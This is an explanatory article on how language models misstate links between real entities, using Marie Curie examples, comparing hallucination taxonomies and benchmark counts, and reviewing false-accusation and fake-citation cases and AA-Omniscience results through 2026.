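# False links between entities: how language models misstate facts and why the errors are hard to remove

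## What it means for a model to link entities wrongly

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. Many of these facts connect one named thing to another, such as a person to a birthplace, a novel to its author or a company to its founder. Models usually get the famous connections right, but they also produce plausible sentences that state a false connection between real names.

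In this field, an *entity* is a particular thing that has a name, such as a person, place, work, organisation or date. A *relation* is the way two entities connect, such as "born in" or "wrote". "Entity-relation distortion" is a fair description of false links between entities, but it is not a standard technical term. Researchers write of entity errors, relation errors and fabrication, usually under the broader heading of "hallucination".

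### How a model produces a factual sentence

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product:

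P(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. No term in the product stands for truth.

Given the opening "Marie Curie was born in", a model might assign "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and spread the rest over "Poland", "Paris" and thousands of other tokens (the numbers here are only illustrative). Nearly every run would then produce a true sentence. Far fewer sentences on the web state who supervised her doctorate, so after "Marie Curie's doctoral supervisor was", the probability may spread over several French physicists, with "Henri" at 0.40 and "Gabriel" at 0.35. If the model samples "Henri", that word becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next token, and "Becquerel" becomes by far the most likely continuation. The model produces this false sentence by the same steps as a true one, and just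 as fluently.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. In the main phase, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the weights are adjusted slightly to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Text that repeatedly gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace changes the weights in this way. *Parametric memory* is what a model has stored through this process. It contains no separate list of facts that anyone could open and correct.

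Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested this memory by turning facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. On 305 general-knowledge questions, the best model they tried, BERT-large, had the right word among its ten most likely answers 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a system built specially to extract relations from text. BERT-large is much smaller and less capable than present models, and nobody had trained it to answer questions. A 2020 study, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, measured how many facts a model can store. A network with 125 million weights memorised 1 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 95% accuracy, and 5 million with 79%.

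Prompting a model for a fact is very different from querying a database. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) illustrates this with Barack Obama's birthplace. A database query specifies the person and the relation by their codes and retrieves the matching entry, whereas a model receives the words "Barack Obama was born in" and returns the most likely next word. The difference matters most when the fact is missing. A database returns an empty result, but a model always produces some continuation, because its probabilities add up to one whatever it has learned. That continuation can be "I don't know" if training has made those words likely enough.

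Language models are more reliable on facts that follow patterns than on arbitrary ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts spelling, which follows patterns that models learn with scale, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. The supervisor of a thesis from 1903 is closer to the pet's birthday. Unless the training text recorded the supervisor's name often enough, the model can infer only what kind of person it was, such as a physicist, probably French, active around 1900.

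A model's other source of information is its *context*, the text it receives when it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents a search tool has fetched. If the context includes a page about Curie's thesis, the model can copy the supervisor's name instead of recalling it. Researchers call answering from parametric memory alone *closed-book* answering.

Pre-training only teaches a model to continue text, so developers usually train it in two further stages to answer questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe these stages in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model on people's rankings of responses, then adjust the first so that its output scores well. Both stages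 make the model more useful, but they also affect what it does when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Huang and colleagues point out that traditional fine-tuning supplies a full answer to every instruction, even when the answer goes beyond what the model stored in pre-training. This rewards the model for producing the form of an answer whether or not it has the knowledge.

### One life and four false statements

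Researchers commonly write a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). This notation, also used in databases, is the usual simplification. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes in its mathematics that all factual knowledge fits this form.

Many facts don't fit neatly into a triple. According to the Nobel Prize website's page *Nobel Prize in Physics 1903*, half of that year's prize went to Henri Becquerel and a quarter each to Pierre and Marie Curie. The triple (Marie Curie, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with, Henri Becquerel) puts the prize and the year into the relation and leaves out Pierre and the unequal shares. It is still true, and it is small enough to check on its own, which makes triples useful for studying errors.

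A model could misstate these two true facts in several ways. The statements in the left-hand column are false examples, invented rather than taken from a model's output.

| False statement | Kind of error | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Łódź. | Entity error | She was born in Warsaw. |
| Henri Becquerel supervised Marie Curie's doctorate. | Relation error | Gabriel Lippmann supervised it. Becquerel shared a Nobel Prize with her. |
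| Marie Curie won the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband. | Merger of two people | Her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie, won it with her own husband, Frédéric Joliot. |
| In 1926 Marie Curie published *The Patient Element*, a book of essays on laboratory life. | Fabrication | The book is an invention. |

In an *entity error*, a statement has the right kind of relation but gets one of the entities wrong. For example, a model might write that Marie Curie was born in Łódź. This sounds plausible because Łódź is a Polish city, but anyone who looks up her birthplace will catch the error immediately. The Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* gives Warsaw in its opening lines.

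The merger draws on a real overlap between mother and daughter, who share a surname and a field. Each won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and each shared a Nobel Prize with her husband. Every part of the false sentence is true of one of them. The error is clear from the dates, since Pierre died in 1906, according to the questions and answers on the Nobel Prize website, *Marie Curie* (2008), and Marie died in 1934.

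*Fabrication* means a statement about an invented entity, or an invented and uncheckable statement about a real one. No fact directly contradicts such a statement. Huang and colleagues give the example of a "Parisian tiger" that the building of the Eiffel Tower supposedly drove to extinction. To refute the claim about the tiger, or the one about the book of essays, a reader has to search and find nothing, which is slower and less conclusive than finding a different birthplace.

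The Becquerel sentence is less artificial than the other three, because the same error appears in an online encyclopedia. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marie Curie* lists Lippmann as her advisor, at the University of Paris. But New World Encyclopedia's *Marie Curie* states that she completed her doctorate under Becquerel's supervision, and the same sentence credits the degree to the industrial physics and chemistry school where Pierre taught. Becquerel and the school were both part of her life, but neither link to her doctorate is correct.

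The false claim that Becquerel supervised Curie's thesis passes the quick checks a careful reader might make. Both people existed, and a search for the two names together returns many pages confirming that they worked on the same subject and shared a prize. The period and topic also fit, since Curie wrote her thesis on radioactive substances a few years after Becquerel's discovery. A reader who knows a little of the history is probably more inclined to believe the claim than one who knows none. Readers would find the error only by searching for who supervised the thesis, and nothing in the sentence prompts them to do that.

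If a model did produce this sentence, we couldn't tell from the output alone where the claim came from. The model might have copied it from a page like the encyclopedia's. Huang and colleagues would class this as an *imitative falsehood*, a repetition of something wrong in the training data. Or the model might have put the claim together from the strong association between the two names, without any false source. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments in which researchers control the model's training data.

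The boundary between entity errors and relation errors is also less clear than the table suggests. Written as (Marie Curie, doctoral supervisor, Henri Becquerel), the same sentence looks like an entity error, with Becquerel in place of Lippmann. It counts as a relation error because the two entities are real and have a true connection of another kind, which the sentence replaces with a false one. Huang and colleagues rely on the same judgement when they count "Edison invented the telephone" as an entity error, because Alexander Graham Bell belongs there, and "Edison invented the light bulb" as a relation error, because Edison did improve the light bulb. Two competent annotators could label the Becquerel sentence differently without either making a mistake.

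### False, unfaithful or merely out of date

All four invented statements are examples of *factuality hallucination*, in which a model presents as fact something that is false or unsupported. In a *faithfulness hallucination*, a model departs from the text or instructions it was given. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a document places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.

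Whether a sentence is true is a separate question from whether it is faithful to its source. Suppose a user pastes in an encyclopedia article that wrongly names Becquerel as Curie's supervisor and asks for a summary. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while one that silently substitutes Lippmann is true but unfaithful. Which is better depends on whether the user wanted to know about Curie or about the article. The same problem affects any system that fetches documents before it answers, because an answer that is perfectly faithful to a document is only as accurate as the document.

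Earlier research on summarisation and translation used another pair of terms that is still in use. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source text, and an *extrinsic* one adds something that can't be confirmed from the source. These terms don't fit closed-book answers well, because such answers have no source text.

Outdated statements need separate treatment because the link they describe once existed. "Marie Curie is the only woman to have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" was true from 1911 until 1935, when her daughter won it. A model trained only on text from 1930 would have had good reason to produce that sentence. A model's weights stay fixed after training ends, while offices, records and marriages keep changing. Newer text can correct an outdated statement, but no newer text will make Becquerel the supervisor. A plain triple has no date, so it does not indicate whether a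 statement is outdated or was never true.

A model that lacks recent knowledge may fabricate an answer that was never true, rather than give an outdated one. In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, a model is asked about the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and replies that Michelle Obama has announced her candidacy and leads in the polls.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

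Many researchers dislike "hallucination", the field's main term for these errors. In ordinary and medical use, the word means perceiving something that is absent, and a language model perceives nothing. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that the word is misleading if taken literally, because the errors come from training data and the probabilistic way models generate text, not from disordered experience.

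The main alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation", a clinical word for the false accounts that some patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) favours the word because it does not suggest that models have sensory experience, is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and does not imply malice. The paper also acknowledges that both words are "anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry", so the change would replace a bad comparison with a somewhat better one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred a third word, "fabrication", although that word suggests intent.

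Researchers also disagree about which errors the word "hallucination" should cover, and this disagreement has larger practical consequences. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the others included answers in which the model had signalled that it was unsure. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that confident errors and openly uncertain ones should be kept apart, and 4 said they had done so in their own work. The argument for separating them is that a reader who sees "I'm not sure, but perhaps Becquerel" has a reason to check the answer that "Becquerel supervised her doctorate" doesn't give.

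Kim and colleagues therefore reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, which they classify by asking the same question in many wordings and settings. Suppose a model has wrongly named Becquerel as Curie's supervisor. If it answers "Lippmann" to any rewording that adds no hints, the information was accessible, and they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If the model never gives the right name but admits uncertainty at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination. If every answer commits to a wrong name, they call it a *confabulation*.

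These labels depend on how many paraphrases are tried. Another wording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that is truly out of reach. In the proposal's tests, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. Petroni and colleagues had already treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different sentence around the blank sometimes produced the right word. The proposal doesn't settle the vocabulary, because it limits "confabulation" to confident errors that survive rephrasing, while most people who prefer the word use it for everything that others call hallucination.

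## Kinds of error, how common each is, and recorded cases

Researchers measure how common each kind of error is by having people read a model's answers, mark the false passages and label each one. The counts depend on the set of labels available, which differs between research groups.

### Three sets of labels

Huang and colleagues group entity errors and relation errors as *factual contradictions*, because known facts refute both. Their other group, *factual fabrication*, includes unverifiable claims, such as the one about the Parisian tiger, and exaggerations, which they call "overclaims". For example, the same invented answer about the Eiffel Tower credits the building with starting the global green architecture movement. They count this as an overclaim because the movement has many roots.

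*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) uses six error labels, a scheme known as FAVA after the error-detecting model that accompanies it. For contradictions, the label depends on which edit would correct the sentence. An *entity* error is one where swapping a single entity makes the whole sentence true, as when a model gives the footballer Lionel Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June. A *relation* error is in the words that connect the entities. For example, "Messi acquired PSG" reverses who acquired whom. A sentence is *contradictory* if no small edit can make it true.

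FAVA's other three labels cover statements that lack support. An *invented* statement names something that does not exist, a *subjective* one presents an opinion as fact, and an *unverifiable* one makes a factual claim that a web search neither supports nor contradicts. Mishra and colleagues' example of an unverifiable statement is that Messi sings to his family in his spare time.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven labels, seven of them for faithfulness. Its factuality labels partly describe what went wrong inside the model. In a *recall error*, the model gets a single fact wrong because it failed to retrieve it correctly. In an *inference error*, the model garbles a fact, for example by confusing two people or periods, leaving out a key detail or reversing cause and effect. A *fabricated entity* is one that does not exist, while a *fictional attribution* attaches an uncheckable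 claim or quotation to a real entity.

| Scheme | Known facts contradict the statement | Nothing supports the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Entity error, relation error | Unverifiable claim, overclaim |
| Mishra and colleagues (FAVA) | Entity, relation, contradictory | Invented, subjective, unverifiable |
| Xu and colleagues (HAD) | Recall error, inference error | Fabricated entity, fictional attribution |

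The schemes classify the sentence "Henri Becquerel supervised Marie Curie's doctorate" differently. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, it can be an entity error or a relation error. In FAVA, it is most naturally an entity error, because replacing Becquerel with Lippmann makes the sentence true. In HAD, it could be a recall error, because it is a single false fact, or an inference error, because the model may have confused two physicists in Curie's life. An annotator can't choose between those two from the sentence alone, because the choice depends on whether the model lacked Lippmann's name or mixed up the two men.

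When a model falsely links two real, associated entities, changing one name often corrects the sentence, so FAVA's annotators would probably label it an entity error. A low count of relation errors in FAVA therefore doesn't show that these false links are rare.

The opening example in HAD has the same ambiguity. It lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models, but TF-IDF, though a real method from the same field, is a formula for weighting words. Xu and colleagues label this a recall error and replace TF-IDF with the name of another model. They could equally have kept TF-IDF and corrected what the sentence claims about it.

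The schemes agree much more on how to classify things that don't exist. The nonexistent book of essays attributed to Curie is an unverifiable claim in Huang and colleagues' scheme, an invented statement in FAVA and a fabricated entity in HAD. These labels mean nearly the same thing.

Xu and colleagues' own data suggest that the finer distinctions are hard to apply. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, insert an error of a specified type into each of a set of correct answers. After an automatic filter removed the obvious failures, the researchers checked 1,240 of the altered answers, and only 66% met the definition and their other criteria without further editing. The detector they trained on such data often passed recall and inference errors as correct, and it sometimes confused the two types. Because GPT-4o was told which type of error to insert, the number of each type in HAD does not indicate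 how often models make them.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the labels used in many benchmarks. They found the same broad groups of error, such as conflicts with the evidence, unsupported additions, and local errors in a name or verb, under many names. But they call the matches between schemes "many-to-many", because one label often corresponds to several in another scheme, and vice versa. For instance, FAVA's "invented" and "unverifiable" both correspond to what other benchmarks call unsupported. A label's meaning also depends on the task and on the evidence that annotators may consult. Two benchmarks can therefore report different shares of "contradictions" for the same model without either being wrong.

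Belikova and Rykov also group benchmarks by whether a model made the errors in normal use, researchers provoked them (for example, by withholding a necessary document), or researchers or another model inserted them. Only the errors from normal use can show how common each kind of error is. Belikova and Rykov place FAVA's benchmark among those with inserted errors. This appears to be a mistake, because Mishra and colleagues' annotators marked genuine model answers, and the inserted errors are in the separate data that trained the detector.

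### Counts from annotated answers

Mishra and colleagues collected 600 answers to 200 requests for information. The answers came from a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. Twenty students, half of them graduate students in language processing, marked the errors, and two of them read each answer. All three models are long out of date, so the figures are useful mainly as history. For each model, the table gives each kind of error as a rounded percentage of all the errors marked in its answers.

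| Kind of error | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 43 | 49 | 56 |
| Relation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradictory | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Invented | 14 | 17 | 10 |
| Subjective | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Entity errors made up 48.3% of all errors across the three models, but the paper's introduction gives the other types a share of over 60%, which is inconsistent. The larger Llama model had a higher share of entity errors than the smaller one, but it didn't necessarily get more names wrong, because the share also rises when other kinds of error become less frequent. The larger model had at least one error in 64.9% of its answers, against 70.2% for the smaller. The students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% of the time on its exact type.

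*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) is a much newer and larger collection of 4,000 questions in Arabic, divided equally between Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Each question has an answer from Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, an Arabic-centred model with about nine billion weights, which is small by current standards. One expert per subject marked the errors, two trained research assistants reviewed every record, and the expert settled any disagreement.

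The annotators counted an answer as wrong if it contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They found 1,789 wrong answers (44.7%), which contained 2,419 separate errors. Bekhouche and colleagues set the model to choose the most probable token at every step, so none of these errors came from random sampling.

The errors were often a small part of an otherwise correct answer. When asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate, the model correctly named the chapter, al-Hajj, and the first verse, 18, but gave the second as verse 29 instead of 77. The marked error is two characters long. Across the collection, half of the marked passages had six words or fewer.

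Bekhouche and colleagues sort errors into five broad types and 22 subtypes. Contradictions of known facts made up 58.9% of the errors, faulty use of evidence 27.4%, and fabrications 11.1%. The remaining 2.6% were failures of logic or answers that were irrelevant or unintelligible. The proportions varied greatly by subject.

| Subject | Answers with an error | Errors marked | Most common broad type |
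|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 49.7% | 686 | Faulty use of evidence (60.9%) |
| History | 35.3% | 399 | Contradiction (79.8%) |
| Science | 46.4% | 528 | Contradiction (92.6%) |
| Geography | 47.5% | 806 | Contradiction (59.1%) |

Fabrications were concentrated in geography, where they made up 28.7% of the errors, compared with 11.1% across all four subjects. Given the number of errors marked, these percentages imply that geography supplied roughly 230 of the collection's approximately 270 fabrications. The model rarely fabricated in the other three subjects, a difference that is not visible from the overall figure.

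Bekhouche and colleagues use the term "context inconsistency" for faulty use of evidence, which includes citing the wrong verse, crediting a statement to the wrong source, and adding claims that the evidence doesn't support. This label is also easy to misread, because Huang and colleagues use it for an answer that departs from a supplied document.

Bekhouche and colleagues illustrate wrong source attribution, a kind of faulty evidence, with a model's answer to a question about which prophet practised shipbuilding and which verses mention it. The model answered Moses instead of Noah and gave incorrect verses. But the triple (Moses, practised, shipbuilding) is an ordinary entity error, and FAVA's annotators would probably have marked it as one. Some of the difference between Islamic knowledge and the other subjects may therefore come from how errors were labelled, and some from questions that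 asked for verses as well as names.

The experts and the reviewers agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error and 0.80 on the error's finer type. However, the reviewers were checking records that the experts had already labelled, which makes agreement more likely than if both had labelled the records independently. This is one reason the gap between these scores and FAVA's isn't good evidence that the newer labels are clearer.

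FAVA and HalluTruthQA-4K contain similar proportions of some kinds of error, but the two collections should not be combined, nor the proportions treated as constant across language models. Contradictions of some kind make up between about two thirds and four fifths of the errors in FAVA and 58.9% of those in HalluTruthQA-4K. Fabricated things account for 14.1% and 11.1%, respectively.

The share of contradictions would have been 93% in a collection of only science questions, and a collection with more geography questions would have contained far more fabrications.

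Error rates also vary with the length of the answer and the type of request. In HalluTruthQA-4K, 20.2% of answers with five words or fewer contained an error, compared with 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words, since a longer answer usually makes more claims. Beyond 30 words, the rate was between 51% and 56%. Mishra and colleagues found fewer errors in answers to one of their four sets of requests, and suggest that its questions needed less knowledge or concerned popular facts, such as the length of the American Revolutionary War.

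Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English examples, each marked by several people. They compared each person's marks with those of the majority of the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was 0.653 for the characters marked, but 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly. People mostly agreed on roughly where the problem was, but one person may mark a single long error where another marks two short ones.

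All such counts probably have another bias, because inventions take longer to detect than wrong names. Annotators who spend about ten minutes on each answer, as Mishra and colleagues' students did, are likely to catch a wrong birthday but miss some errors that need a longer search. These may well include false links between two people who really knew each other.

### False accusations against real people

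A chatbot described Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. It replaced the true triple (Bernklau, reported on, the crime) with a false one (Bernklau, committed, the crime). This is a relation error in the strict sense, because the person and the crimes were real and only the stated relation between them was wrong. A quick search would do little to expose the error, because a reporter's name appears beside the crimes in his articles. That proximity is also an obvious possible cause of the error, but only controlled training experiments can test this.

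In the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, ChatGPT invented the crime itself. According to Silicon UK, he asked the chatbot in August 2024 who he was. It replied that two of his young sons had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that the story also included the attempted murder of a third son, and that it correctly gave the number and sex of Holmen's children and the name of his home town.

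| Triple in the answer | True or false |
|---|---|
| (Holmen, home town, Trondheim) | True |
| (Holmen, father of, sons) | True |
| (Holmen, murdered, two of his sons) | False, and no such crime took place |
| (Holmen, received, a 21-year prison sentence) | False, and no such trial took place |

The true details make the false claim more dangerous, because someone who knew Holmen slightly could confirm the town and the sons and might then trust the rest. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes Holmen as saying that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken EU data protection law.

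Nobody has established where the answer came from. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real case behind the story. The source of the true details is also unclear. Silicon UK reports that Holmen asked the question among a string of other prompts, so the model may have had some of those details in its context rather than in its parameters.

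The case also shows a weakness in the labels. FAVA's annotators judge a statement by what they can find on the web, which has little about private people. An annotator who searched for Holmen before his complaint became public might have found no evidence for or against the murder accusation. The correct label would then have been "unverifiable", the same as for the claim that Messi sings to his family, even though Holmen himself could have refuted the accusation immediately.

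### Invented and misused court decisions

Chatbots used for legal research often cite court decisions that don't exist or don't support the argument being made. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to a legal database and used ChatGPT for research. Their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had made, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

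These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains. Its entry for the case records ten instances of invented case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. The invented decisions carried the names of real judges, and the court ordered the lawyers to write to each judge. A triple such as (a real judge, wrote, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*) therefore links a real person to an invented work.

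LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in court filings. The percentages below show the share of each kind and come from Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The triples are simplified versions of claims made in such filings.

| Error | Share | Triple | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented decision | 53% | (invented decision, supports, legal point) | The decision does not exist |
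| Misrepresented decision | 26% | (real decision, supports, legal point) | The link |
| False quotation | 20% | (real decision, contains, quoted words) | The link |

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case that belongs in the lower two rows. In May 2026 a judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. After a clerk caught other invented quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it through.

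UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new requirement in one US state's court rules to verify that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Looking up the case name would catch the errors in the first row of the table, but catching the others requires reading the decision.

Invention is far more prominent here than in the annotated answers, where it accounted for 10% to 17% of errors in FAVA and 11.1% in HalluTruthQA-4K. The form of legal citations may partly explain this. Charlotin told the AFP news agency that citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. But courts are much more likely to notice a decision that doesn't exist than one that is subtly misdescribed, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

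### From recorded cases to rates

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases worldwide when he updated it on 17 May 2026. The legal software vendor Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, after an update on 10 October. The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that no court noticed or thought worth mentioning, and it depends partly on people sending in examples.

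A rough equation shows why such a total can't give an error rate:

recorded cases = answers requested × share with an error × share filed unchecked × share noticed by a court × share that reaches the database

The database supplies only the number of recorded cases, which can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose the share of answers with an error falls by half while three times as many people use chatbots to draft filings. If nothing else changes, the number of recorded cases rises by 50%.

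The same difficulty affects comparisons between products. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed the database's cases from June 2023 to October 2025, leaving out people who represented themselves. The tool was unnamed in most of these cases, and ChatGPT accounted for half of the rest. That share might reflect how often ChatGPT invents court decisions, or simply how many lawyers use it.

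Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Legal Reader counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, though the running total since 2023 kept growing. The fall could mean that models invent fewer court decisions, that lawyers check more carefully, or that recent rulings haven't yet reached the database.

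False accusations are even harder to count. Holmen discovered the one against him because he asked about himself. If an employer or a neighbour had asked instead, he might never have known. Measuring a rate requires asking a fixed set of questions and checking every answer, including those nobody complained about.

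## How often current models state false facts

Researchers usually use a closed-book test to measure how often a model states false facts. The model can give the right answer, give a wrong one, or say that it doesn't know. Most tests report only the share of right answers, so a false answer lowers the score no more than an "I don't know" does, even though only the false answer misleads anyone.

### Why accuracy needs a second number

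AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, keeps the two apart. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort a model's answers into c correct, i incorrect, p partly correct (accurate, but not at the right level of detail) and a abstentions. They then calculate three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

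The net score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels a right one, and an abstention counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partly correct answers. One has a hallucination rate of 10%, and the other has a rate of 85%.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
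|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 10% rate | 600 | 40 | 360 | 56 | 6% |
| Model with an 85% rate | 600 | 340 | 60 | 26 | 36% |

Accuracy alone would rank these models as equals, yet the second gives more than eight times as many false answers.

The hallucination rate is just as misleading without the accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than the earlier GPT-5.2 but gave fewer false answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reported its accuracy of 57% and hallucination rate of 86%, and concluded that leading models were not improving, only becoming surer of themselves when wrong. But the rate applies only to the 43% of questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 80% on the results page of Artificial Analysis'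 *AA-Omniscience* for 4 March 2026, but it got fewer questions right and gave false answers to about 45% of all questions.

### What AA-Omniscience asks

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. Each has one short answer, such as a name, date, number or place. An example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The answer key lists Faulkner County, so "Polk County" counts as incorrect. That mistake would be an entity error, but the test doesn't sort mistakes by kind, and many of its questions are about quantities or software versions.

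An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. It revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard. Before each question, the model under test receives an instruction to give only the answer, or to admit that it doesn't know, which is better than answering wrongly. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

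An openly uncertain guess counts as an abstention, so the test measures confident errors, as Kim and colleagues recommend. In one grading example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. A response that offers Alvin Goldman or Ginet as possibilities, with a disclaimer that the model doesn't know, is graded "not attempted".

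These figures do not measure how often a chatbot misleads its users in everyday conversation. The hard questions raise the number of errors, while the explicit instruction to abstain lowers it. The questions are all in English and draw heavily on sources from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 helped write them, which may favour related models. Different models led in different subjects in the first results, so a model's overall figure can hide a weakness in one subject, such as law.

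### From November 2025 to November 2026

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth. The best results have since improved a great deal. The middle row below comes from the 24 April 2026 edition of *AA-Omniscience*, and the last row from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) on 1 November.

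| Date and version | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, v1 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| April 2026, v1 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| November 2026, v1.1 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions in October 2026, which had become too easy to reveal differences between models. Most models scored lower on the new version, so the rise in the best accuracy from 57% to 68% probably understates the progress.

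Models might also have improved by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes as a sample, in which case they should do better on those than on the private ones. But across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points higher on the private questions, and the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991).

In November 2026 a different model leads each column. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions falsely, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% falsely. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers about 9 more correctly than Carbon, but also about 17 more falsely.

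Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% but much lower accuracy. Its net score is not among the top three, so by the same arithmetic it gets fewer than half of the questions right. It gives false answers to roughly 2% to 4% of all questions, few enough that mistakes in an automatically written answer key could account for some of the apparent errors.

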